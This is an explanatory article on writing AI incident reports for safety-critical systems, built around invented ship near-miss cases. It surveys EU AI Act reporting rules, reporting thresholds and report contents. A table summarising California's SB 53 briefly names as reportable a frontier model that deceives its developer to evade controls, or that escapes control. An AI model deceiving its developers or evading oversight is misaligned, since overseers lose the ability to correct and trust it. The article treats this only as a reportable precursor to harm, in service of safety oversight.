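# Incident reports for AI systems in safety-critical operation: what they should contain and how they lead to corrections

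## What is an AI incident report, and who needs it?

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system in service caused harm, nearly caused it, or failed in a way that could cause it in future. The people running the system usually write the report. They describe what happened, the conditions at the time, how they responded and, as far as they know, why it happened. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries, above all aviation. AI systems now help to navigate ships, drive cars and read medical scans. One difficulty in reporting on them is that the organisation that sees a failure often cannot repair it.

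In an invented case from shipping, a cargo ship is crossing a fishing ground at night in light fog. Its collision-avoidance system combines radar and camera images, detects other vessels with a trained model and adjusts the ship's course to avoid them. A small wooden fishing boat appears on the display for a few seconds and then disappears. No alarm sounds, and the ship holds its course. The officer on watch happens to see a faint light ahead, takes manual control and steers clear, and nobody is harmed.

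The weakness in this story is an ordinary one. The sample maintenance record in Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) concerns a detection model that needed retraining to find small vessels better at night and in moderate fog, after feedback from operators. (Bureau Veritas is a classification society, a body that sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them.)

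### Who knows what

After that night, the shipping company has most of the facts, including the officer's account, the weather, the traffic and the system's logs. But it cannot tell from these why the boat vanished from the display, and it cannot change the model. It first needs to know whether the next watch may leave the system on.

The supplier's engineers, by contrast, know what images the model was trained on and how it scored on small craft in the dark. They may also have heard similar complaints from other ships. But they know nothing about this event until somebody tells them, and they will struggle to reproduce it without the sensor recordings.

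A regulator knows the rules the system had to meet and whatever other companies have reported. It has to judge whether its approval of the system still holds and whether other ships are in danger. An accident investigator starts with almost no information, and may never investigate a near miss without injuries. If an investigation does open, the investigator must be independent of both companies and needs both to have kept their evidence.

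*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem across AI in general: signs of trouble are scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and the developers of downstream applications, and no single organisation sees them all. For ships, Bureau Veritas recommends that the company using a system monitor it, document significant events and report to the supplier any incidents that call for a corrective update. Under this arrangement, the company using the system is the first to judge what needs correcting, even though it knows the least about the model.

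### The terms, and where usage differs

Three sets of definitions overlap here, and they differ more in wording than in ideas. The first is in the European Union's AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces it. The second is in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The code is non-mandatory and is for governments to apply from 1 July 2026. The third set comes from Bureau Veritas.

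| Term | Meaning | Where other usage differs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The organisation that runs the AI system in service, such as a shipping company or airline | The AI Act has "deployer" for this, and its "operator" also takes in providers, importers and distributors. IMO's "remote operator" is a person at the controls |
| Provider | The organisation that supplies the system under its own name and can issue updates to it, perhaps building on other developers' components | For Bureau Veritas, whoever develops the system and makes it available |
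| Incident | An event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm | The AI Act defines only a "serious incident" |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not, through intervention or luck | Outside the AI Act's "serious incident" |
| Malfunction | A failure of the system to do what its specification requires, dangerous or not | IMO separates a fault (an abnormal condition) from a failure (the loss of a function) |
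| Significant event | Any incident, near miss or malfunction important enough for a written report | Bureau Veritas also includes misuse, shifts in the input data and any triggering of a safeguard |
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the system's designers meant it to work, such as visibility, traffic and sensor availability | IMO includes internal conditions, such as a failed component |
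| Degraded state | Operation with a fault or limitation that could lead to a fallback state | Bureau Veritas adds that operation can continue without immediate risk |
| Fallback state | A predefined state that the system enters when it can no longer keep within its normal operating limits | Bureau Veritas requires that the system has reached a "minimum risk condition" |

The cargo ship had a near miss, but whether it also had a malfunction is harder to settle, and the answer may decide who pays for the repair. The system malfunctioned if the provider promised in its documentation that it would detect small craft at night. If the documentation puts darkness and fog outside the operational design domain, the system worked as specified and the shipping company should not have relied on it in those conditions. The two companies have opposite interests in where the domain's boundary lies.

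The ship also doesn't fit either of the last two rows well. A crew can manage a degraded state or a fallback state only if a person or software has noticed the trouble, and here neither had until the officer looked out of the window. IMO's term "unsafe state" fits better. It describes a system that is working beyond its limits or capabilities but has not entered a fallback state.

The legal definition matters most for near misses. A "serious incident" under the AI Act has to lead, directly or indirectly, to an outcome such as a death or serious harm to property, so the lost fishing boat does not count. McGregor (2020) explains in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that in aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" is an event that substantially raised the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew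 quickly puts out is an incident. An airline may therefore file as an incident something that European AI law would leave out. Legal definitions also change. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the Act's definition of "safety component", a term that helps determine which systems count as high-risk.

### Three purposes for one document

The provider's engineers will want to use the officer's report to correct the system on this ship. Other shipping companies with the same model on board could use it as a warning. If the fishing boat's owner complains, or another boat is later harmed, a regulator or a court may use the report to decide who was responsible.

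Engineers need a detailed and candid report to correct the system. They want the software version, the raw recordings and any awkward facts, for instance that the officer had silenced an earlier alarm because it kept going off for no reason. They also welcome guesses about the cause, even if these turn out to be wrong.

A warning doesn't need most of that. It has to reach other crews before anyone is sure of the cause, and be clear enough for a tired officer to understand which product is affected, in what conditions, and what to do tonight.

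Holding someone responsible is a slow process. It requires naming those involved and establishing facts that will hold up when challenged, and the accused party should have a chance to answer.

These aims conflict when a single document has to serve all of them. An officer who expects a prosecutor to read the report has a reason to leave out the silenced alarm, and a company's lawyers have a reason to remove the guesses. If everyone waits until the facts are firm enough for a court, the other ships keep sailing without a warning. If the warning goes out early and names people, it may accuse the wrong ones.

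A near-miss report can help operators avoid a similar event without giving engineers enough information to correct the system. *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts*, published by CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for seafarers, describes an uncrewed craft and its support vessel that left a fuelling jetty just as a crowd of sailing boats came into the harbour. Neither could manoeuvre safely. CHIRP drew separate lessons for port authorities, for managers (plan for crowded water) and for seafarers (if the picture is unclear, do not move). Another harbour master could act on these lessons the same day, but an engineer could do very little with the report because it identifies neither the craft nor its software and gives no sensor data. The software may not have failed at all, since CHIRP's analysis is about traffic, communication and complacency.

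Designers of AI reporting schemes have not agreed on the main purpose of an incident report. Sidhu and colleagues find that a report might be meant to support a full analysis of causes, only to flag events that deserve investigation, or to help find patterns across many events, and that each purpose requires different information.

### Where a report can go

A report to the provider is the most direct route to a correction. It can be technical and frank, and it can stay private, but then people outside the operator and provider may never learn of the incident. A report to an authority reaches someone who can compel action and alert other operators. However, the authority may be unable to work out what went wrong inside a model, and the operator will word the report with penalties in mind.

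An independent investigation differs from both because the investigators are not parties to the event. They gather evidence from everyone and test one account against another. Riviera, a maritime news outlet, reported that the UK Department for Transport's Marine Accident Investigation Branch had opened an investigation into the collision between the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and an uncrewed vessel, X-18, in a North Sea wind farm on 19 September 2025. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, published by the confidential reporting scheme CHIRP, describes a similar event. The crewed boat was "reportedly" steaming into the sun's reflection, and its crew did not see the low-lying craft, which sank. CHIRP can pass that explanation on to other seafarers, but an investigator is needed to establish whether it is true.

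Schemes also differ in what obliges or encourages people to use them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, supplies useful definitions of the first two kinds:

- Under mandatory reporting, organisations must report certain events because regulations require it, usually to a government agency.
- Under voluntary reporting, individuals and groups may report and receive encouragement to do so, often with guidance on how.
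- Under confidential reporting, the body that receives the report protects the reporter's identity; CHIRP deletes all personal details once it has completed a report, according to CHIRP's *Tumindig, Magsalita, Manatiling Ligtas!* (2025), the Filipino edition of its maritime bulletin.

CSET adds reporting by citizens, meaning the public, journalists and watchdog groups. At sea, the obvious outside reporters are the crews of other vessels. CHIRP encourages mariners who meet an uncrewed vessel to note its broadcast identity and report any departure from the collision regulations. The fishing skipper in the invented case may have seen something that isn't in the cargo ship's logs.

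CSET argues for using all these channels together, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. It argues by analogy with other sectors. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, while investigation boards in transport identified root causes that safety measures could then address. Although this evidence doesn't come from AI, the healthcare experience is a good reason not to rely on voluntary reporting alone.

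### Public databases

Finally, a report can go to a public collection. The best known, the AI Incident Database, was started to give AI developers the kind of shared record of past incidents that aviation has. McGregor imagined product managers and engineers searching it before building something. For example, someone designing a self-driving car could learn from a case in China in which a woman was publicly shamed for jaywalking because an image-recognition system mistook her picture on the side of a bus for her. The database accepts near harms as well as harms, so the fishing boat incident would in principle qualify.

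In practice it would probably never appear there, because the database relies on published reports, mainly from the news and trade press, and no journalist was on the bridge. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents that the database held in March 2025, with 4,743 associated reports. They accept the criticism that press coverage seldom has enough technical detail to help a developer avoid the same mistake. The database's editors have tried to fill this gap by collecting official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have had one since that effort began.

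*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with a second public database, the AIAAIC Repository. Both depend on volunteers and offer no incentive to report. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The two databases had only six data fields in common, and neither recorded enough detail for analysing causes.

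One exception is a study, cited by Richards and colleagues, of the first pedestrian death in a crash with an autonomous vehicle. The researcher Carl Macrae identified twenty-four distinct sources of risk, which he could do because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. Richards and colleagues make a good case that public databases are useful for showing which companies answer for failures and which keep quiet, but providers shouldn't expect to learn from these databases what to repair.

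### What learned systems add

Much of this also applies to a faulty radar or a sticking valve, but a system that learned its behaviour from data is harder to report on, partly because that behaviour can change. A provider can retrain the model and send out the new version with no visible change to the ship. In the sample record from Bureau Veritas, the update to the detection model takes twelve and a half minutes. If the officer's report omits the version number, the engineers may spend weeks examining a model that the ship was not running. Behaviour can also worsen without an update when the ship moves to waters unlike those in the training data.

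AI systems can also fail silently. A broken radar goes blank, but a model that misses a boat keeps running as it would if the sea were empty. Monitoring may not catch this. The sample operating log from Bureau Veritas records the model's confidence in each output, with a lowest score of 81% against a required 80%, but a boat that the model never detects produces no output to score. Average accuracy can also hide the problem. The sample detector passes its accuracy test with 0.905 against a threshold of 0.90, although the same document lists reduced accuracy in low light among its limitations.

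People are therefore still needed to detect incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The proportion could be quite different on a ship's bridge. But if automated monitoring misses that many incidents in a data centre, an operator should not assume that a night was safe because the log shows no incidents.

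Finally, many operators may use the same model, so a blind spot in it is present in every copy, whereas a worn valve affects only one ship. Ten shipping companies might each see the model lose track of a boat once, blame fog, and decide that a single odd event isn't worth reporting. Only the provider could see the pattern, and only if all ten reported it. The copies may also behave differently, since each operator has its own cameras and sails in different waters. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether to count such recurrences as one incident or many. Counting them as one makes a widespread defect look rare, but counting them separately can make a widely used model look worse than an obscure one that fails more often per voyage, unless somebody also records how many ships carry each model.

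## Which events should be reported, and how soon?

If ten shipping companies each see a boat vanish from the display once, they will probably report it only if a rule requires them to. An officer on night watch must be able to apply that rule without knowing the cause. The rule must also exclude most of what happens on a bridge, or there will be too many reports for anyone to read.

### Six possible triggers

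| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Deaths, injuries and damage, which are hard to overlook | Every warning that came before the harm |
| Potential harm | Near misses | Dangers that nobody recognised; people also disagree about what could have happened |
| Departure from the design domain | Use in fog, ice or traffic that the system was not built for | Failures inside the domain, and departures that no sensor registers |
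| Entry into a fallback state | Trouble that the system itself detected | Trouble it did not detect |
| Human override | Silent failures, if a person notices them | Failures that the person missed too |
| Repeated minor faults | Slow deterioration, and defects spread across a fleet | The first event, and any failure that is rare but severe |

If the provider's documentation allowed for darkness and light fog, the incident with the lost fishing boat meets only two of these triggers, potential harm and human override, and only because the officer happened to look up.

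Overrides are worth recording even though most mean little. Software can log every one without anyone having to judge the danger, and the officer can add a short reason, such as "vessel not on display" or "pilot's request". Someone ashore can then search the log for cases where the display failed to show a vessel.

If the officer had not looked up and the ship had passed the boat with fifty metres to spare, nothing would have triggered a report. An operator finds such events only by looking for them, for instance by replaying a sample of recordings and checking the model's detections against a second sensor or a human reviewer. Such a miss should count as an event on the day someone discovers it, even if the voyage ended weeks earlier.

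### What European law counts as serious

The EU's AI Act relies on harm. Its Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes and explains, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
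- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the draft guidance, a hospital stay is enough to count as serious harm to health. Property damage counts only if it stops the property from serving its purpose and costs more than 5% of the purchase price. An infrastructure failure is irreversible if, for example, a substation would take years to replace.

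The word "indirectly" matters because ships, aircraft and hospitals mostly use AI alongside a person who makes the final decision. The Commission's test is whether the harm would have happened without the failure. If software misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it chooses the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly caused the harm. But the draft excludes harm that comes from users' "unexpected errors", or from use that is neither within the intended purpose nor reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can therefore argue against reporting whenever a human made the last mistake. The draft doesn't settle whether an officer who trusts a clear display in fog is making an unexpected error or a foreseeable one, and the provider is the first to judge.

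### The deadlines

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the operator becomes aware of the event:

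- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement" (broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states)
- ten days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report
- fifteen days for other serious incidents

A provider thus has five times as long to report a death as to report a destroyed substation. The limits are less generous than they look because the provider may file an incomplete report first and a complete one later. An operator must also tell the provider about an incident at once, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance.

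The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Meanwhile the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft counts software updates to the components involved as such alterations. A provider that wants to release a quick fix therefore has good reason to report early.

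### What the Act leaves to other laws

Much of the equipment in this field is outside these rules. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI in products covered by Section B of its Annex I, which include motor vehicles, aircraft and marine equipment, and Article 73 isn't one of them. The draft guidance explains that these products have their own regulatory frameworks. If the cargo ship had run down the fishing boat and drowned its crew, Article 73 would have required no report, assuming the collision-avoidance system counts as marine equipment. Any duty to report would have come from maritime law.

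In July 2026 EU lawmakers moved machinery into the same section and told the Commission to carry the substance of Article 73 over into machinery law by August 2028. Their instruction for aviation was weaker. Aviation rulemakers must take into account the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI, which don't include incident reporting. Holistic AI's *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces both sets of amendments.

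Providers of medical devices report under Article 73 only when an incident breaches fundamental-rights obligations, so a misread scan that kills a patient falls under medical-device law. The same limit applies to stand-alone high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties. The Commission's draft places AI used to run electricity, gas, water and road traffic in this group.

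A narrower reporting duty under the AI Act need not mean less reporting, because other EU laws also require it. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, covers incidents that caused severe disruption or could have. It requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after the notification. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive also covers potential disruption. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have also had to report severe incidents affecting the security of products with digital elements. Security law will not cover every failure, though, since a detector that fails at night without anyone attacking it is not a security incident.

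### Which dates hold after the 2026 amendments

Published sources give different dates for when Article 73 of the EU AI Act begins to apply. An online edition of the Act gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in critical infrastructure and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

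On a literal reading, the earlier date is right. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the general application date did not move. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, also reads the delay as limited to Chapter III.

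But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed part of Chapter III contains both the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and the operator's duty to inform the provider. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the Chapter III rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The central bank's dates therefore look like the ones to plan for, although this is an inference from how the articles fit together and the Commission has not confirmed it.

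A recital in the amending regulation extends the exemption to new units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A provider could therefore keep selling a pre-2028 system for years without coming under Article 73, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If retraining a model to correct a blind spot counts as a significant design change, it would trigger the reporting duty, which may discourage providers from making the correction.

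The Commission's draft guidance doesn't resolve any of this. Article 73 required guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft, with a draft reporting template, on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). No final version appears to have followed. The draft is missing some examples, and it leaves the overlap between the AI Act and sector laws for the Commission to specify later. Providers can use it to prepare, but its 24-hour and 5% figures may still change.

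### Separate rules for developers of general models

Another group of reporting laws applies to companies that develop the largest general-purpose models, often called frontier models. These laws have had more public attention and are easy to confuse with the ones above. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines.

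| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, defined largely on California's model | 72 hours |
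| EU code of practice | The AI Act's serious incidents, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of model weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm |

California's deception trigger is unusual because it requires no injury. It makes a model's deceptive behaviour reportable as a precursor to harm, except in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. Loss of control is reportable only if somebody is hurt. Under the EU code, near misses appear mainly as supporting data in reports of serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that one prominent incident at a frontier developer in July 2026 was reportable under the AI Act, but that future ones may not be.

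The EU's template for these developers is further along than the one for high-risk systems. The Commission published it on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

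None of this requires a shipping company, an airline or a hospital to report anything. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than a ship's object detector needs. Even if an operator uses a product built on a frontier model, the frontier rules require the model's developer to report, and the developer may never hear of a failure on board.

### How low should the threshold be?

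The argument for a low threshold is that rare harms usually have more frequent precursors. If a detector misses one small boat in every 500, and crews notice 99 of every 100 misses in time, there will be about one collision for every 50,000 encounters and 99 near misses for each collision. If crews must report near misses, the provider has dozens of chances to find the blind spot before a collision, instead of receiving its first report after one.

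Reporting near misses helps prevent collisions only if both have the same cause. For example, investigators can't learn why a model loses track of wooden boats from a hundred false alarms about seagulls. It also depends on crews recognising near misses.

The main argument against broad reporting is the number of reports it would produce. In a fleet of 200 ships, if officers on each ship override the system three times a day, requiring a report for every override would produce 219,000 reports a year. Reading them at five minutes each would take 18,250 hours, or about ten people working full time, and the report about the lost fishing boat would be easy to miss. Officers who write reports after a long watch and never hear back will start to write less, or stop.

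The Commission makes a similar argument when it says that limiting reports to serious incidents has a "filtering function", sparing authorities information they don't need to act on. Yet the same draft lists early warning of harmful patterns as an aim of Article 73. That aim is hard to reconcile with the limit, because authorities can learn of a pattern under this rule only after several people have been hurt.

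Different recipients need different reporting thresholds, and much of the dispute comes from assuming a single one. A national authority that watches thousands of products needs a high threshold, but a provider, which has to find the defect, can handle a much lower one if it can search logs automatically. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 review with nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the level of risk that materialised and the enforcement of reporting as separate design choices. A scheme can therefore make reports of harm mandatory and reports of near misses voluntary.

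### Three tiers, tried on five events

An operator could put this into practice with three tiers:

- **Urgent.** Somebody was hurt, or only luck or a last-moment intervention prevented it, or other users of the system may be in the same danger now. The operator notifies the provider within 24 hours with whatever facts it has, along with any authority that sector law names.
- **Written.** A safety function failed, or the system worked outside its design domain, without putting anyone in immediate danger. The provider gets a written report within 72 hours.
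- **Logged.** Overrides, brief faults and fallbacks that worked as designed go into an automatic log. Somebody reviews it monthly, and three similar entries within 30 days call for a written report.

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines follow NIS2. The limit of three faults in 30 days is only illustrative. A real limit should depend on exposure, because three faults on one ship are more significant than three across 200 ships.

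Here is how five invented events would fare:

1. *The lost fishing boat.* This is urgent. A chance glimpse prevented a collision, and every ship with the same model may have the same blind spot.
2. *A hospital's software gives low priority to a scan that shows bleeding in the brain. A radiologist reaches it three hours late, and the patient needs emergency surgery.* This is also urgent, although nobody yet knows whether the delay made the surgery necessary. Working that out could take weeks, and other hospitals are using the software today.
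3. *Salt spray covers a ferry's camera in open water. The system announces the problem, enters its fallback state and hands over to the crew.* A log entry is enough. In a crowded harbour entrance, where the crew would have had much less time, the same handover would deserve a written report.
4. *An automated shuttle bus brakes sharply for shadows eleven times in a month, and the attendant overrides it each time.* Each event belongs in the log, but the third should already have produced a written report. If a standing passenger falls and is hurt, the event is urgent.
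5. *A cargo drone flies for four minutes in icing conditions that its documentation excludes, then lands normally. An analyst notices a week later.* This calls for a written report, with the 72 hours running from the analyst's discovery. The failure to notice the ice is as important as the ice itself.

The tiers cover the fishing boat and shuttle bus events, which a harm-based rule would ignore, without requiring the ferry's routine handover to be reported to the provider. They are weaker where they depend on judgement. A shipping company that wants to avoid sending an urgent notice can decide that its officer was vigilant rather than lucky, and the fishing boat event then needs only a written report or a log entry. A partial remedy is to have someone other than the crew's manager classify each event by the worst outcome that was reasonably possible, and to lower the tier later if the facts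 allow.

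## What should the report contain?

A report sent within 24 hours can include only the facts known on the first morning. In a second invented event, a cargo ship is crossing a North Sea fishing ground at 12 knots on a rainy night. Version 4.2.1 of its collision-avoidance system is steering, and a remote operator in a control centre ashore is supervising. At 02:14:02 the system displays a wooden fishing boat about 750 metres ahead. Eight seconds later, before the ship has begun to turn, the boat disappears from the display. No alarm sounds. At 02:14:31 the operator notices a faint light on the camera feed, and at 02:14:36 she overrides the system and turns the ship to starboard. The boat reappears on the display at 02:14:50, 40 seconds after it disappeared. The ship has covered about 250 metres in that time. The vessels pass 90 metres apart at about 02:16.

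Nobody yet knows why the boat disappeared, but if the shipping company records the right facts, it can warn its other ships and give the provider most of what it needs to start investigating.

### A model from nuclear power

US nuclear plants have worked to a detailed specification for event reports since 1984. Under 10 CFR 50.73, a rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a plant must file a "licensee event report" after any of a listed set of failures. The report opens with a short abstract. A narrative follows, which the plant must write for someone who knows reactor design in general but not this particular plant. Where they apply, it covers:

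- operating conditions before the event, and any equipment already out of service that contributed to it
- dates and approximate times
- the manufacturer and model number of each failed component, how it failed, by what mechanism and with what effect
- the other systems or functions affected, if the component served several
- how staff discovered each failure
- which safety systems responded, and whether they did so automatically or by hand
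- how long a failed set of safety equipment stayed out of service
- the causes, including the circumstances of any human error

The plant then assesses what the event meant for safety, which includes naming the equipment that could have done the job of whatever failed. It describes its planned corrections, refers to similar earlier events at the plant, and names a person who can answer questions.

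Most of this carries over to AI. The ship's report should be written for an engineer who understands detection models but has never been aboard. The assessment of backup equipment is especially useful after a near miss because it shows how much there was to keep the failure from causing an accident. On this ship, as far as anyone knows, the only safeguard was one person looking at the right screen.

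The nuclear rule is a poorer fit for identifying the failed part. A manufacturer and model number are enough to identify a pump, but not a trained model that the provider can replace overnight. A nuclear plant can also take a pump apart, and it has 60 days to file its report, since a separate rule covers urgent notifications by telephone. The shipping company can't examine the model's internals and should file its initial report within a day, so the nuclear report is a better guide to a follow-up report than to an initial one. Even so, the nuclear rule requires causes and failure mechanisms only "if known", and an initial report on an AI system needs the same allowance.

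### Which system, when and where

The report should give the software version, the model version, the settings and the sensors fitted. If the shipping company can't see some of these, it should note that, since the provider can often read them from the log. Both version numbers are needed because the software version alone may not identify which model was running. In the sample documentation from Bureau Veritas, the model has its own version number, separate from those of the operating system, the software and its libraries, and model updates reach the ship by satellite.

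In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited twelve forms and proposals for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told them that to make a repair, they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it, and the location. Most of the forms collected only the model's name, or left the rest to free text. The European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is more specific, with separate fields for serial number, lot number, software version and firmware version.

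Times should be exact to the second, because engineers use them to find the right stretch of recording. The report should also name the clock used for each timestamp. On the cargo ship, the time of the display gap comes from the ship's log, while the time of the override comes from the control centre's. If the two clocks differ by 15 seconds, the remote operator may have acted just after the boat reappeared instead of 14 seconds before. The Commission's template has a field for the "date and time" of detection, but the format printed beside it allows only a date.

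It is safer to record the end of an event and the state of the system separately, because "end date" is ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template defines it as the moment the system returned to normal functioning. Even that is ambiguous for the ship, since the boat reappeared after 40 seconds but the weakness that hid it is presumably still there.

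The position matters too. With it, the provider can look up the weather, the traffic and the state of the sea for itself.

### Conditions, mode and people

The report should give the weather conditions next to the limits in the provider's documentation. A general phrase such as "bad weather" can put the same event inside or outside the design domain, depending on which limit the reader applies. In the sample documents from Bureau Veritas, one table allows operation at night and in rain, fog and moderate storms, while another requires visibility of more than two nautical miles. A ship in rain with visibility of 1.5 nautical miles meets the first requirement but not the second. The report should therefore state the visibility and how it was determined. It should also record the state of the sensors, since the same sample requires at least 90% data coverage from them.

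"Autonomous mode" is similarly vague. Bureau Veritas distinguishes five degrees of automation, from a system that takes no action to one that informs people only in an emergency. It adds four degrees of human oversight, from a person involved in every decision to a person who intervenes only afterwards. The cargo ship's system acted without asking for approval, but a person was monitoring it and could step in at once. A provider needs to know this because the correction might be either a better alarm for that person or a better detector.

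The section on the remote operator should list the facts: what she could see, what she noticed and when, what she did, and how many ships she was supervising. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET proposal for the contents of mandatory reports, recommends that investigators examine how far users trusted and depended on the system. An initial report can provide facts for that examination without judging anyone. For example, it should record that she "noticed a light at 02:14:31", which is useful to an engineer, rather than that she "was slow to react", which is a premature judgment.

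### What the system put out

This field should contain only what someone could observe, such as what appeared on the display, which alarms sounded, and what commands went to the rudder. In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, reporters describe what the system did or failed to do and leave out causal explanations. For the cargo ship, "Failed to detect a fishing boat" would be wrong, because the system detected the boat and then lost it, and engineers would look for those two faults in different places.

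The report should also include what did not happen. No alarm sounded, the ship did not change course by itself, and the system did not enter a degraded or fallback state.

The report should include the system's output itself, because summary scores may not reveal an error. The hour covered by the Bureau Veritas sample log included a 30-second false collision warning, yet every score in the log was within its limits.

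### Affected subsystems

When one part of a ship's system fails, other parts may malfunction without being broken, and a flat list of "affected subsystems" doesn't show which part failed first. The Bureau Veritas sample event report on the false collision warning lists the collision-avoidance system, the autonomous navigation system and the radar data. According to the report, radar noise in intense weather produced the false warning, and the autonomous navigation was then disabled as a precaution. Someone who read only the list might start checking the navigation software, which was not at fault.

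It is better to give each part a role in the event:

- **Where the fault arose.** This is often unknown at first. The report can still narrow it down, for example to "somewhere between the sensors and the display".
- **What it reached.** These parts received bad information and acted on it. The cargo ship's course planner kept straight on because, as far as its data went, the sea ahead was empty.
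- **Which safeguards held or failed.** A safeguard may have worked, tried and failed, never been triggered, or been switched off. Each calls for a different correction.

The report should describe each part's normal job, what changed, for how long, and whether the part is back in service. The nuclear rule's three terms are useful for this. The failure *mode* is what an observer sees from outside (the boat vanishes), the *mechanism* is the process that produced the failure (perhaps a score that fell below a threshold), and the *effect* is how the failure affected the rest of the ship. With a learned model, the operator can usually report the mode and the effect on the first day but has to leave the mechanism to the provider.

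Two safeguards may also be less independent than they appear. The nuclear rule requires a report when a single cause disables safety equipment that should have been independent. Similarly, if a single model merges a ship's radar and camera signals, one fault in that model can disable both ways of detecting a boat. The report should therefore note which safeguards depended on the part that failed.

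The Bureau Veritas guidelines are little help in tracing such effects. They require the event report to list the affected subsystems, but they do not cover the integration of machine learning into larger systems.

### Harm, cause and what happens tonight

The report should record actual and potential harm separately. On the first morning, the reporter often doesn't know enough to enter "none" for actual harm. The remote operator knows that nobody on her cargo ship was hurt, but nobody has spoken to the crew of the fishing boat, which was hit by the ship's wake from 90 metres away.

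The description of potential harm should include the margin that was left and whatever prevented the accident. When the boat reappeared, it was still about 450 metres away, or a little over 70 seconds at 12 knots. Nobody knows yet whether the system would have turned in time without help. The provider may be able to find out by simulation, so the report should give the distances and leave the question open.

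The report should put a suspected cause in its own field, with the evidence for it and a clear statement of how confident the writer is. Otherwise, readers may mistake a guess for a finding.

Containment is what the operator does immediately, such as steering by hand at night. Correction removes the cause and usually has to come from the provider. Bureau Veritas has one heading for measures already taken and another for corrective actions at the "next maintenance". Since the next maintenance could be weeks away, the report should specify who ordered the containment, which ships it covers and under what conditions it would end.

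The last group concerns other installations. The shipping company can list its own ships that run version 4.2.1, but only the provider can list those of other customers. The Commission's template has a field for the estimated number of users affected, but none for other installations at risk. A near miss with a widely sold product affects almost no users, but hundreds of other installations may be at risk.

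### The maritime guidelines, and a check against the risk assessment

Section 2 of the Bureau Veritas guidelines already covers much of this. Under Article 7.1, the company using the system should monitor the quality of the incoming data, the accuracy of the outputs, whether the system stays within its intended use, and how people work with it. The system's operation log records its actions, its state and the surrounding conditions. For each significant event, the ship's management or crew then write a report with eight entries: the time range, a description, the reason, the affected subsystems, the potential impacts on each, the measures taken, the corrections for the next maintenance, and the people notified.

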